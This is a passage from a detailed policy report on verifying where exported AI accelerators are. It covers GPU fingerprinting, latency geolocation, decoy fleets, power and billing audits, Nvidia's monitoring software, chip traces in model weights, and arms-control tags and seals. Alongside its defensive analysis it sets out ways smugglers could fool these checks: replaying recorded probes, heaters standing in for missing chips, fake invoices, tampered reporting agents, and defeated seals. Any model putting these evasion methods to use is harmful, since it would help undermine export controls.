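To check location, Alpay and Alpay timed connections to a machine containing a B200 from RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices with published positions. They excluded one of the 169 devices because it reported an impossibly fast reply. Measurements from the other 168 placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed data center and ruled out all 11 false locations they tried. The result depends on having a landmark, a device with a known position, nearby. The closest landmark to the B200 gave a distance limit of 79 km, but the tightest limit for a V100 was 298 km. An earlier attempt with 30 landmarks gave a limit of 3,168 km, which couldn't rule out Reykjavik for a machine in Sofia.

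These timings locate the host computer's network port, and any computer in the same building could respond in its place. The fingerprint arrives separately, and hashing it together with the timings shows only that nobody changed the record afterward. Alpay and Alpay argue that a relay would fail because a stand-in GPU can't reproduce the enrolled map, but this holds only if the stand-in runs the probe. The probe has no seed, so a smuggler could send a recording instead.

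They acknowledge that the host can also cut the power, refuse to run the probe, add delay or avoid services that outsiders can reach, and that the certificate doesn't prove the firmware is genuine. If the host refuses, a regulator at least knows where to look.

### Drift with age, heat and repair

Fingerprints can change even if nobody cheats. Laor and colleagues found that accuracy on one set of PCs dropped to 50.3% after a restart. Some machines kept their fingerprints, while others had a different one after every restart. Accuracy in Chrome also fell slightly over 24 days, and a browser update cut it from about 90% to 60%. Laor and colleagues tested only temperatures between 26 and 37 °C, but GPUs under full load run well above 60 °C. Hohentanner and colleagues, by contrast, report stable accuracy under various device conditions, based on more than two million fingerprints.

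Load can also affect recognition. On the L40, the average time for each group barely changed after an hour at full use, but a classifier that could recognise individual groups on an idle card was right only 8.5% of the time on a busy one. After Alpay and Başaran retrained it under load, its accuracy recovered to 91.4%. A regulator could avoid much of this problem by enrolling and checking chips at the same temperature and load, after a fixed warm-up.

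Age is harder to control because transistors slow down at different rates with use. None of these studies followed accelerators for years. Tee and Happel list temperature, transport and power cycling among the conditions that still need testing.

Repairs should cause less trouble. Moving a working package to a new board leaves the racing cores and their wiring in place, so the fingerprint should survive, as the device key does. A new cooler or a different power limit could shift the timings, and a fault that disables a group of cores would permanently change the fingerprint. The owner would then need to re-enroll the chip, which would create the same opportunity for fraud as any other repair.

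The server could follow slow drift by updating its records after every successful check. It could send some enrolled seeds and some new ones in random order, and store the answers to the new ones only if the answers to the enrolled ones match. An owner who can't tell the new seeds from the enrolled ones has to use the real chip for every seed.

### Imitation by modelling

PUFs based on signal delays are called unclonable because nobody can manufacture a second chip with the same delays, but an attacker may still be able to predict their answers. According to *PA-PUF* (2022), researchers have shown that machine learning can efficiently model nearly all of these PUFs. The attacker only needs enough recorded challenges and answers.

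An accelerator's owner is in a far better position than an eavesdropper to learn its fingerprint, because at 2.9 seconds a run he can collect nearly 30,000 responses a day from the chip before he ships it. The L40 measurements suggest that some fingerprints may be simple to learn. A formula with one term for the group of cores and another for the part of the cache explains 87% of the variation in read times, and adding a third term raises this to 98%. The three-term formula uses fewer than 800 numbers to describe a map of more than 36,000 readings.

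The counter race should be harder to predict, because the seed changes the delays and the threads interfere with each other. Tee and Happel haven't tried to break it, and they say a proper attempt would take repeated rounds of attack and redesign. A model that predicted the race might also defeat the timing check, since a simulation wouldn't have to wait for real delays.

Tee and Happel suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs and keeping some in reserve, so that a smuggler who could imitate the known ones would still risk being caught by a new one. But a server can check a fingerprint only against one recorded earlier. Each reserve program therefore has to exist before the chip leaves the factory, so that the chip's fingerprint can be recorded there. Otherwise the regulator has to record it later, when the owner has had time to replace the chip.

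### Who keeps the enrolment records

A registry of fingerprints has to hold the expected answers, so anyone who stole it could answer every future check for a diverted accelerator with a small computer and no GPU. A registry of device keys needs only public keys, which a thief can't use to sign anything. Even the list of seeds is sensitive, because an owner who knew the seeds could run them all and record the answers before shipping the chip.

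The seeds also run out, because the server can safely use each one only once. Checking a chip every month for five years takes 60 seeds. With 8 enrolment runs per seed, as in Tee and Happel's test, the factory would spend about 23 minutes enrolling each chip. That is reasonable for one H200 but a significant amount of time for a maker that tests hundreds of thousands of chips.

The maker could enrol the chips, keep the full records and give the regulator only the seeds and answers for the coming month, so a theft from the regulator would expose little. The regulator would then depend on the maker's honesty and security, as it already does for device keys.

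Accelerators already in data centers would be enrolled on the owner's premises, where the owner could present a different GPU. As with retrofitted enclosures, the best safeguard would be the chip's own signed report, so the fingerprint would initially be only as trustworthy as the key that signs the report.

### What a fingerprint ties together

The counter race uses all the groups of cores, whereas a signature does not. If the registered chip stayed at the declared site but had lost many of its cores, its fingerprint should change. In a package with two compute dies, a race that included both would tie both to the identity.

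The race barely uses the accelerator's main memory, though, so a chip with several failed memory stacks could still pass. A regulator would also need a timed memory task.

A fingerprint is most useful alongside the key. The chip could run the race that produces its fingerprint and sign the result with its device key. A smuggler would then need both the extracted key and a convincing imitation of that particular chip. Until someone has measured the error rates on thousands of accelerators, a regulator could treat a mismatched fingerprint as a reason to inspect the chip or ask for its return, but not as proof of diversion.

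## Can power, utilization and billing records expose a decoy fleet?

A site full of working accelerators draws a lot of electricity, has breakdowns at a fairly steady rate and usually earns money. A regulator who suspects that some of the accelerators are decoys can check for these signs. The owner keeps many of the records and can falsify them, but power companies, landlords, banks and customers keep records too.

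### What a decoy fleet could contain

An owner could use more convincing but more expensive hardware instead of filling the whole site with replicas like those in the alleged Super Micro scheme.

| Contents | What it can do | What it can't produce |
|---|---|---|
| Inert shells | Pass a count of boxes | A signed reply, a power draw or any work |
| Faulty accelerators that still sign | Answer pings | Full-speed results, sustained power draw or much paid work |
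| Weaker accelerators | Do real work and earn some rent | The speed of the listed model, or its rent |
| A small genuine cluster | Everything, at its own size | Power, work and income to match a larger order |

Faulty and weaker accelerators sign with their own keys, so they help a smuggler only if he registered them in place of the chips he diverted.

A small genuine cluster makes a larger order more credible. Visitors can see it running, customers can confirm that they rent it, and the owner can cite it when ordering ten times as many chips. The front companies that CNAS describes fit this pattern. Their records are genuine, so a regulator has to notice that the power use and billing are too small for the number of chips ordered.

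### The profile of a working site

Suppose a company says it runs 10,000 H100s. Each chip draws up to 700 W, so at full load the chips alone need 7 MW. Nvidia's own eight-GPU H100 server draws up to 10.2 kW, so 1,250 servers need about 12.8 MW, and cooling adds more. At an illustrative $2 per chip per hour, the fleet would earn about $175 million a year if customers rented every chip all the time.

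The table compares that site with two others that also claim 10,000 accelerators but have fewer. Its figures are based on two assumptions: an idle H100 draws 100 W, and owners replace accelerators at the 0.45% yearly rate found at the Delta supercomputer.

| Record | 10,000 present | 6,000 present | 1,000 present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip power, all busy | 7 MW | 4.2 MW | 0.7 MW |
| Chip power, all idle | 1 MW | 0.6 MW | 0.1 MW |
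| Yearly rent, always rented | $175 million | $105 million | $18 million |
| Replacements a year | 45 | 27 | 4 or 5 |

The operator of the site with 1,000 accelerators would have trouble explaining any of these figures. The site with 6,000 is a harder case, because honestly run sites also differ by 40% or more.

### Electricity

A power reading gives a minimum number of working accelerators. If the chips together draw *S* and one chip can draw at most *p*, the number of working chips *n* satisfies

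n ≥ S / p

If the chips draw 4 MW, there must be at least 5,714 H100s, unless something else is using the power. But 10,000 H100s would also draw 4 MW if each were busy half the time and idle the rest, which is a normal level of use, similar to Delta's. An owner who had diverted 4,000 of those chips could draw the same 4 MW, and get the same power bill, by keeping the other 6,000 busy 94% of the time.

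The owner could also run electric heaters to replace the power draw of missing chips. Matching one H100 at full draw takes about 6,100 kWh a year, which costs roughly $610 at 10 cents per kWh, compared with the roughly $23,000 per chip that Alan Hao Hsu paid. Replacing the draw of 4,000 chips would take 2.8 MW of heaters, which an inspector could find by following the cables.

The size of a data center's power connection is harder to fake than its electricity use, because a landlord or power company sets it in advance. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that in April 2026 the landlord of a Malaysian data center used by Megaspeed ended the contract and gave its 68.4 MW to someone else. If servers could have used all of that power, it would have supported about 54,000 H100s, at 10.2 kW for every eight. Megaspeed had reportedly imported at least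 136,000 GPUs. This doesn't show that any were missing, because Megaspeed also used other sites. But a regulator could collect the power capacity of every site and check whether the total was enough for all the GPUs the company had bought. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says that Nvidia examined Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the GPUs, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

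Avellar and Grunewald make a similar point about inspections. Even without a list of serial numbers, an inspector who knows roughly how many chips a company bought can notice if its building is too small for them.

### Cooling, network traffic and breakdowns

Nearly all the electricity a server uses becomes heat, so 7 MW of chips needs at least 7 MW of cooling. Cooling equipment and water bills can therefore expose a forged power bill, but not heaters run in place of accelerators, because both warm the building in the same way.

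Network traffic is weak evidence by itself. A cluster that trains one model for months moves enormous amounts of data between its own servers but may send little outside, so a quiet internet connection doesn't prove that a fleet is a decoy. An owner could also send meaningless data cheaply, and an outsider couldn't distinguish it from real customer traffic, which is usually encrypted.

Records made inside the data center would be better evidence. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, proposes taps on the network cables that capture evidence of what the hardware did. The owner keeps the data and gives the checker only signed hashes. Later, the checker picks a random part of the data, and the owner has to open it in a secure environment that discloses only what both sides agreed on in advance. An owner who invented the work would have to keep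 the false records consistent for months. But the scheme would require the owner to install new equipment and store a lot of confidential data, which is a heavy burden if the only question is whether the chips are there.

Breakdowns can help expose a decoy fleet because its owner may forget to fake them. Even at the low end of the uncertain range for Delta's replacement rate, 0.16% a year, a site with 10,000 working accelerators would average 16 replacements. The chance of having none in a year would be about one in 9 million. The owner could invent some failures, unless the registry makes owners return failed parts.

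### Busy chips and useful work

Nvidia's standard utilization figure is the share of time that any program was running on the GPU. It doesn't measure how much of the chip the program used, so a trivial program can push the figure to 100%. Power draw can help reveal this, since a GPU that shows 100% utilization while drawing 150 W is probably doing very little.

Filler programs can also raise the power draw, as Monfared and colleagues' hash puzzles did, so a high reading can't prove that a customer was using the chip.

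The pattern over time is more informative. In a large training run, thousands of accelerators compute together and then pause together to exchange results or save progress. Meta reported that a data center's power draw could jump by tens of megawatts when the GPUs training Llama 3 did this. An owner could produce the same pattern by training a throwaway model, but that requires real accelerators, so filler work is much better at hiding that chips are idle than that they are missing.

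A regulator could use that by combining a power meter with the timed memory and arithmetic tasks. If the server challenges all 10,000 accelerators at a moment the owner can't predict, chip power at the site should rise toward 7 MW. Heaters could imitate the rise, but they couldn't return the answers, and accelerators in another country would answer late. The power company's meter is probably too slow for this test, so the regulator would have to install a faster one. Many meters record energy in 15-minute blocks, and a ten-second test that raised the power from 4 to 7 MW would add only about 8 kWh to a block of 1,000 kWh.

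### Customers and invoices

Ten thousand accelerators can supply 87.6 million accelerator-hours a year. A cloud company that has only 1,000 can sell at most a tenth of that to real customers, so invoices for the rest would have to be false or missing.

An owner might explain low income by saying that business is bad. This excuse is easy to make, but it becomes less believable each time the company buys more accelerators. It also doesn't clear the owner of suspicion, because a company with thousands of idle chips has a good reason to sell them.

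The owner could instead invoice accomplices and refund their payments. To make 6,000 accelerators appear to earn as much as 10,000, the owner would need about $70 million of false invoices a year. If taxes, bank charges and the accomplices' share took 10% of that, the scheme would cost $7 million a year, nearly three times as much as running heaters in place of the 4,000 missing chips. It would also leave bank transfers and tax filings in several companies' names. A regulator could choose customers at random and ask what they had used the accelerators for.

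Billing records are much more useful if each one lists the identities of the accelerators the customer used. Otherwise, $105 million in revenue could come from 6,000 chips rented all the time or 10,000 rented 60% of the time. If the records did list identities and an operator had only 6,000 of its 10,000 registered chips, the other 4,000 would never appear on an invoice. These checks don't work for companies that use their own accelerators, such as AI developers, because they have no rental customers to ask.

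### Compute provisioning audits

Avellar and Grunewald propose audits of how much computing each cloud company provides to each customer. They designed the audits for a possible future rule that would limit how much computing foreign cloud companies could sell to non-US customers, but the same data could help find missing chips.

A cloud company would collect its allocation logs, which show which machines each customer used and when, along with billing records and any available data on utilization or power. For each customer, it would calculate the total number of arithmetic operations *C*:

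C = F × u × t × N

Here *F* is the accelerator's peak speed in operations per second, *u* is the utilization, *t* is the number of seconds in use and *N* is the number of accelerators. The company would compare the total with all the hours it had billed and report twice a year. If it couldn't measure utilization, it could assume a standard value or estimate it from power use.

A customer who uses 10,000 H100s for a year at 50% utilization performs about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations (C), the same total as 6,000 H100s at 83%. If the auditor assumes a standard utilization (u) and takes the number of accelerators (N) from the owner's logs, an accelerator in Shanghai adds as much to the total as one in Malaysia. To detect diversion, an auditor would have to measure u and count only the accelerators that had signed a reply during the period.

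A limit on how much computing an owner may sell would make sales figures harder to falsify. An owner hiding diverted chips has reason to overstate the computing he provides, while an owner who exceeds the limit has reason to understate it. If the same audit enforces both the limit and the rule against diversion, an owner who invents customers to account for missing chips has those sales counted against his limit.

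Avellar and Grunewald expect some customers to cheat too, by spreading their work over several cloud companies to stay under a limit, so they suggest a shared database like those that banks use to detect fraud. They rate the audits as moderately effective and fairly intrusive, and acknowledge that most of their proposed checks rely partly on documents that the owner could forge. Some of the data is already available, because data centers that the US has approved as "validated end users" must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

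### What Fleet Intelligence reports, and to whom

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already collects much of this data. When Nvidia announced it in December 2025, it was optional, and customers installed and managed it themselves. It could read data from GPUs but not change anything, and Nvidia said its GPUs had no tracking hardware or kill switches. Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that operators could decline to take part, so the software was unlikely to do much against smuggling.

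Nvidia has since made it compulsory for some customers. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported that computing companies in Southeast Asia must enroll to become Nvidia Cloud Partners, a status that brings preferred access to Nvidia's chips. On November 30, Nvidia announced a wider requirement for AI cloud companies outside the US. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the software will verify which chips these companies have, and where, for audits by the Commerce Department. Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement starts or exactly how auditors will check locations, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

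The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists what the agent sends, including each GPU's serial number, model, memory size and clock speeds, and the server's public internet address and last start-up time. The agent also counts memory errors and failed memory repairs. The dashboard graphs each machine's utilization, temperature and power, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, and customers can set alerts for low utilization.

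These data would reveal most decoy fleets if the owner reported them honestly:

- Inert shells wouldn't appear at all.
- Faulty accelerators would show errors or too little memory.
- Weaker accelerators would appear under their own model names.
- A small genuine cluster would produce normal graphs for too few machines.

But the agent runs on the owner's computer, and Nvidia has published its code, so the owner could change it to send false readings. Signed reports would be harder to fake, but Nvidia says the service supports attestation only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation. Although the H100 can also sign reports for confidential computing, for now Fleet Intelligence would identify it by a serial number that the owner's software reads. Even on a Blackwell GPU, the signature covers firmware and settings but apparently not the power and utilization figures.

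Nvidia's technical post says the Fleet Intelligence agent streams data to a cloud service that Nvidia manages, which seems to conflict with the main criticism, that the software gives no data directly to Nvidia. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* explains that the data goes to Nvidia's cloud platform, but the customer uses it to produce proof of compliance, and Nvidia doesn't use the service to catch smugglers on its own. Tom's Hardware also reports that Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer who runs the software.

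So the critics are right about how the service works in practice, though perhaps not about where the data is. A customer who controls what an auditor sees can show the 6,000 accelerators that work and leave out the rest. Nvidia could close that gap by comparing the serial numbers it has sold with the ones that report to its service. If a chip it sold to a Malaysian cloud company had never reported, that would be a lead. Nobody would have to look at a customer's workloads, but Nvidia would need resellers' records to learn who should have each chip.

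Nvidia says the software covers about 100,000 GPUs. That figure measures how widely customers use the software, and Megaspeed alone had reportedly imported more GPUs than that.

### Hardware traces in model weights

A regulator can also look for what somebody made with the missing computing power. On November 12, 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published a report through his research group, Unemployment Labs, in which he claimed to identify the chips used to make six Chinese AI models. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed the models and published their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. DePue found patterns in the weights that matched Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, which the US doesn't allow Nvidia to sell to China without a license.

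Before training, a developer fills the weights with random-looking numbers. Most developers use the PyTorch software, which generates these numbers from a starting value, the seed. PyTorch divides the job among many small workers on the GPU, and the number of workers depends on how many streaming multiprocessors the GPU has. In simplified form, if there are *T* workers, number *q* from worker *j* ends up at position

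j + q × T

counting q from zero. Kasanmascheff gives DePue's example in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. With 48 workers, the first worker fills positions 1, 49 and 97, but with 40 workers it fills positions 1, 41 and 81. The same seed therefore gives a different arrangement on a different GPU.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, each streaming multiprocessor runs 2,048 workers when the set of weights is large. That makes T different for each group of chips:

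| Chips | Streaming multiprocessors | Workers (T) |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and others of the Hopper generation | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200 and B300 (Blackwell) | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200 and GB300 (Blackwell) | 152 | 311,296 |

Training changes most of a model's weights, but not all. The model has a row of weights for each word or symbol it can handle, and that row can keep its original numbers if the word or symbol never occurs in the training data.

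DePue tried about six trillion combinations of seeds and arrangements, then tested the best ones on weights he had left out of the search. With that many attempts, some matches will look good by chance, and he estimated that the best of these would be about 8 standard deviations above random variation. The best match for each of the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385.

He also tested real chips with unmodified PyTorch. A B300 exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. According to the Russian article *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), another 16 rows matched closely, and training had partly altered the last 8. An H100 reproduced none of them. For the older DeepSeek-V3, the H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values, and the B300 failed. Changing the seed by one eliminated the matches. A rented GB200 reproduced all 13 surviving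 rows of Moonshot's Kimi K3. The method also correctly identified the hardware behind all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it.

These tests make it very likely that DeepSeek created V4-Flash's starting weights on a B200 or B300. The evidence for the other five is a little weaker, because AMD's MI300X can produce the same arrangement if someone switches off half or more of its 304 compute units. DePue used small numerical differences to rule this out for V4-Flash and considers it very unlikely for the rest. The US also restricts exports of the MI300X to China.

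Separate research supports the idea that starting values survive training. *SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identified models by the seed their developers had used, even after large-scale training and later adaptation. The method gives no information about chips.

Few outsiders have checked DePue's work. He says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed the results, but he doesn't name them. According to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, DePue's public code covered only five sets of weights by mid-November, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1-Pro were not among them. It also says no outside group had repeated all the tests on physical GPUs by then. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) found no comment from the four companies.

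### From a model to missing chips

DePue's results don't show that anyone diverted a chip. The starting weights could have come from one machine and the training could have run on another, although he thinks the match "supports, without proving, the inference that Blackwell also performed the training". The weights also don't show where the chips were or who owned them, and Chinese companies could apparently rent Blackwells abroad legally when they made these models.

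The method can't tell legal chips from illegal ones within the Hopper generation either. The H100, the H200 and the weakened H800 that Nvidia once sold to China all leave the same pattern, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*.

DePue estimates that the five largest training runs needed about 12,000 Blackwells, including 4,500 for Kimi K3 and 3,000 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. He isn't confident in these numbers, which depend on guesses about how long training took and how efficiently it ran. If they are right, the chips had the computing power of roughly 30,000 H100s, less than 5% of Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025. So the six models could account for only a small part of the smuggled computing power, even if none of their chips were rented.

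Provisioning audits could help distinguish smuggled chips from rented ones. Kimi K3 would have taken 4,500 accelerators for two to three months, or about 6.5 to 9.7 million accelerator-hours. If cloud companies outside China reported their large customers, a rental of that size should appear in their records, perhaps split among several companies or under an intermediary's name. If auditors found no similar rental across these records, the chips would more likely have been in China.

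This method works only for models with published weights, and a developer can avoid leaving a Blackwell pattern by creating the starting values on different hardware. That takes almost no effort, so it will probably be most useful for models whose training began before the method became public. The method still helps fill a gap in public information, since Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found no public sign of the training chips for more than 40% of the models it studied.

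Purchasing records are another way to look for diverted chips inside China. According to Fakti.bg, Reuters examined more than 150 Chinese tenders, investment plans, contracts and company documents and found over 23 billion yuan (about $3.2 billion) worth of data center projects that depend on Nvidia technology. Documents like these are more useful for correcting a registry when they include serial numbers, as in the Gigabyte case. Model weights can't identify individual chips, because every B200 and B300 leaves the same pattern in them.

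## What does arms control teach about tags, seals and substituted items?

Nuclear arms inspectors have decades of experience checking whether the item in front of them is the one on the list. Missiles and fuel rods can't sign messages, so inspectors have relied on numbers, tags, seals and radiation detectors. The owner under inspection is usually a government, which can spend far more on cheating than a chip smuggler can.

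### Too many items or too few

Fetter and Garwin (1989), in *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements*, explain why a total ban on a weapon is easier to verify than a limit. One sighting proves a violation of a ban, but an inspector checking a limit also has to know whether the missile is one too many. Tags can make a limit work more like a ban. If each side gets only as many tags as the limit allows, any missile without a tag is a violation.

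Export controls already work somewhat like a ban inside China, where a single Blackwell chip is a reason to investigate. But US inspectors can't search Chinese data centers. They can visit a site in Malaysia, where the accelerators are legal, so to detect smuggling there they have to notice that hardware is missing.

| Rule | What a cheater hides | Would a fake help? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep no more than a fixed number of missiles | Extra missiles | No, it would count toward the limit |
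| Destroy a number of warheads | Warheads that survive | Yes, the cheater could destroy the fake |
| Keep declared nuclear fuel at its site | Fuel that has left | Yes, it could fill the gap |
| Keep exported accelerators where the registry lists them | Accelerators that have left | Yes, it could fill the gap |

Missile tags addressed the opposite of the smuggling problem. Checks on nuclear fuel and on warhead destruction are closer models for chip tracking.

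### Identifiers under START and New START

START, the 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, required unique identifiers on intercontinental missiles for mobile launchers, which are easier to hide than missiles in silos. The US State Department's *Notification Protocol* for the treaty gave each side five days to report a change in its declared data, including the item's location, the date and, for mobile missiles, the identifier. Inspectors usually read the identifier on the launch canister, the tube that holds the missile. *Annex 6 to the Inspection Protocol* let them read it on the first stage of some missiles if they could see it without opening the canister.

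New START, signed in 2010, extended identifiers to every intercontinental missile, submarine-launched missile and heavy bomber. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020), each side could have 1,550 deployed warheads and 800 launchers and bombers, of which 700 could be deployed. Under New START's *Annex on Inspection Activities*, the identifiers worked as follows:

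1. Each side put a permanent identifier on every missile and bomber and sent the other side the data.
2. The inspecting side chose a site, and restrictions on movement took effect there.
3. Inspectors read the identifiers of the non-deployed missiles at the site, and of any deployed missile they had picked for a warhead inspection.
4. They could then name a second site before finishing at the first, and the host had to take them there within 24 hours.

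The identifier was weak evidence. The host applied it "using its own technology", and the host's escort chose where inspectors stood to read it. The annex didn't require the identifier to be hard to copy. The host also repeated it on the canister and at the launcher, so reading it there didn't show which missile was inside. Even an identifier on the missile covered only the first stage, and a host could have replaced the upper stages without changing it. Similarly, if a chip package's key sits in one die, someone could replace the other dies without changing the key.

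New START could tolerate identifiers applied by the missiles' owner because missiles are large and few, each side watched the other's bases by satellite, and a fake missile would only have used up part of its owner's limit. None of these conditions holds for accelerators. One cloud company, Megaspeed, reportedly imported a number of GPUs 170 times the treaty's limit on launchers and bombers, and satellites can't count GPUs inside a building. Identifiers that owners apply to their own accelerators would be no better than the serial stickers on the alleged Super Micro replicas.

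Arms control's procedures around the identifier carry over better. A regulator could require owners to report every move or sale within five days. It could also ban hardware shipments in or out from the announcement of an inspection until its end, which would be a very small burden for an honest data center. A second inspection within a day would make it hard to move the same working servers between sites.

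New START also shows how easily inspections can end. Russia suspended US inspections of its sites in August 2022, and there have been none since, according to SpaceWar, a military news site. In February 2023 Russia suspended the treaty itself. According to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, Russia promised to keep to the limits but stopped following the verification rules. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the treaty expired on February 5, 2026, without a US reply to Russia's offer to keep observing the limits informally. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* reports that the Kremlin was still calling for urgent talks on October 20, a day after President Trump said he was willing to discuss disarmament with the Russian and Chinese leaders.

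For the treaty's last three years, each side held a list of the other's missiles that it couldn't check on site. A host government could end chip inspections in the same way. The United States has leverage over chip owners that it lacked over Russia, because it can stop selling them accelerators. That threat won't worry an owner who already has enough.

### Reflective particle tags

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, developed a tag that a foreign government couldn't copy even if it had the tag for years. The tag, described in *Reflective Particle Technology for Identification of Critical Components* (Tolk, 1992), is a patch of clear adhesive full of crushed hematite, a shiny mineral. Each particle lies at a random angle, so a different set of particles flashes when the light comes from a different direction.

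Tolk gives the reasoning behind this design. A counterfeiter with the same technology can duplicate anything made to a specification, as criminals had done with the holograms on credit cards. He can also copy surface features and flat patterns, however complicated. A random pattern with depth is the hardest to copy, because he would have to place thousands of tiny reflectors at the right positions and angles.

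An inspector photographs the tag under at least two lights when it's new and again at each visit. Software removes the background, lines up the two images and subtracts one from the other. If *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the brightness of pixel *i* in the old and new images, one simple measure of the difference is

D = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² / (Σ aᵢ² + Σ bᵢ²)

D is 0 for identical images and close to 1 for two unrelated tags, because their bright dots hardly overlap. Experienced people could also reliably match instant photographs of the tags by comparing the patterns of dots, but they couldn't always tell whether one pattern had moved slightly, which is the kind of error a careful counterfeit would contain.

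The tag must also be hard to move to another missile. Sandia chose an adhesive that sticks so firmly that the tag breaks into small pieces if someone tries to peel it off. Since the adhesive holds the particles in place, breaking it destroys the pattern.

Tolk wrote in 1992 that nobody had demonstrated a practical way to copy a well-designed tag, although some adversaries might spend several million dollars on each one. That was a developer's judgment, and tools for making tiny structures have improved greatly since then. But a smuggler would not spend millions to copy the tag on a $23,000 H100, so a tag for accelerators could be weaker and cheaper.

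Choosing where to attach the tag is harder. A tag on the circuit board would identify only the board, and a tag on the package, like Purdue's gold nanoparticle patterns, would usually be covered by a heat sink. The tag reader also has to be within about a millimeter of its earlier position, which isn't practical for 10,000 accelerators in a running data center.

For those reasons, reflective tags would be most useful for accelerators that are too broken to sign a challenge. If the maker photographed a tag on each package at the factory, a laboratory could check whether a dead part that an owner returns is the registered one. Tolk makes the related suggestion that if treaty inspectors can take some tags home at random for analysis, the threat will deter most cheating, and the checks in the field can be simpler.

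### The Buddy Tag

A country may refuse to let anyone attach a tag to a nuclear warhead. In *A Fresh Look at the Buddy-Tag Concept*, DeLand, Glaser and colleagues mention worries about safety and about how much an attached tag could reveal. The Buddy Tag, which Sandia first proposed in the early 1990s, avoids both problems by staying near the warhead without touching it.

*Buddy Tag CONOPS and Requirements* (Brotz, DeLand and colleagues, 2015) describes how buddy tags would work under a treaty that limits a country's total number of warheads. Each side gives the other exactly as many tags as the treaty allows warheads. The host spreads them over its sites so that each site has at least one tag per warhead, and a tag must travel with any warhead that moves. When the other side announces an inspection at short notice, the host may not move any warheads or tags at the site, and inspectors then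 count both.

A host with more warheads than tags could try to bring in spare tags from another site after an inspection is announced, so each tag contains a motion sensor. The sensor must report any move of more than one meter during the inspection period but must not raise an alarm for moves under 75 centimeters. Jordan notes in *Buddy Tag's Motion Sensing and Analysis Subsystem* that the sensor also has to distinguish illegal movement from other disturbances. Each tag must prove that it is authentic and show any tampering.

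Suppose the limit is 1,000 and the host has 1,020 warheads at 20 sites. At least 20 warheads have no tag. If the host leaves one of them at each site, the first inspection will find an untagged warhead. If it puts all 20 at one site, a single random inspection has a 5% chance of finding them, and five inspections at different sites have a 25% chance. The inspections cover only declared sites, so they can't find warheads kept at secret sites.

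The Buddy Tag would do little against chip smuggling. The tag has no connection to the accelerator, so it wouldn't register the accelerator's departure. Inspectors could require a working accelerator for every tag, instead of a tag for every accelerator, but the tag would add nothing to that test because they could ask for the accelerator's signature. Device keys also stop the trick that the tag's motion sensor is meant to catch, because accelerators brought in from another site will each sign with their own key.

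### What Los Alamos found about seals

A seal shows whether someone has opened a container. Unlike a lock, it isn't meant to keep anyone out. Defeating a seal means opening it and then closing or replacing it without anyone noticing.

Physicist Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory spent years testing how well seals work. The seals in Johnston (2006), in *Research on Improving Cargo Security*, range from cheap mechanical ones to expensive electronic ones, and about 19% of the designs had a role in nuclear safeguards. The team defeated every design it studied. Its results for 244 designs were:

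| Measure | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent at the container | 43 seconds | 1.4 minutes |
| Tools and supplies | $5 | $78 |
| Cost of each further attack | 9 cents | 62 cents |
| Time to devise the attack | 12 minutes | 2.3 hours |

Expensive seals were barely better at resisting attack. On average, each extra dollar of price added about a quarter of a second to the attack time, and price explained only about 1% of the variation in attack time (a correlation of 0.10). High-tech designs did little better than low-tech ones.

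At the median speed, one practiced person could defeat the seals on 1,250 servers, which hold 10,000 accelerators, in about 15 hours. The materials would cost just over $100. A regulator who sealed every server and only glanced at each seal would therefore have weak evidence that nobody had opened the servers.

These figures probably overstate how often real attackers would succeed. Los Alamos's testers were specialists, and Johnston and Garcia's *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals* (2002) says that sponsors rarely paid for blind tests of whether inspectors would notice an attack. Johnston and Garcia also graded 289 successful attacks by how careful an inspection they would survive. They couldn't identify any technology that would reveal about 15% of the attacks. A careful enough inspection would reveal the other 85%, though some would require a forensic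 laboratory.

How people use a seal matters more than which one they buy. *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2005) says that defeating a seal is mainly about fooling people, even when the seal is electronic and read by a machine. Inspectors are much better at spotting tampering if they know the likely attacks and have seen examples of attacked seals. But *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) says that users almost never make the simple changes that would help.

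According to Avellar and Grunewald, one defendant in the alleged Super Micro scheme also posed as an employee of the site's lawyers during the visit. They advise inspectors to get the names and credentials of the company's representatives in advance and check them on arrival.

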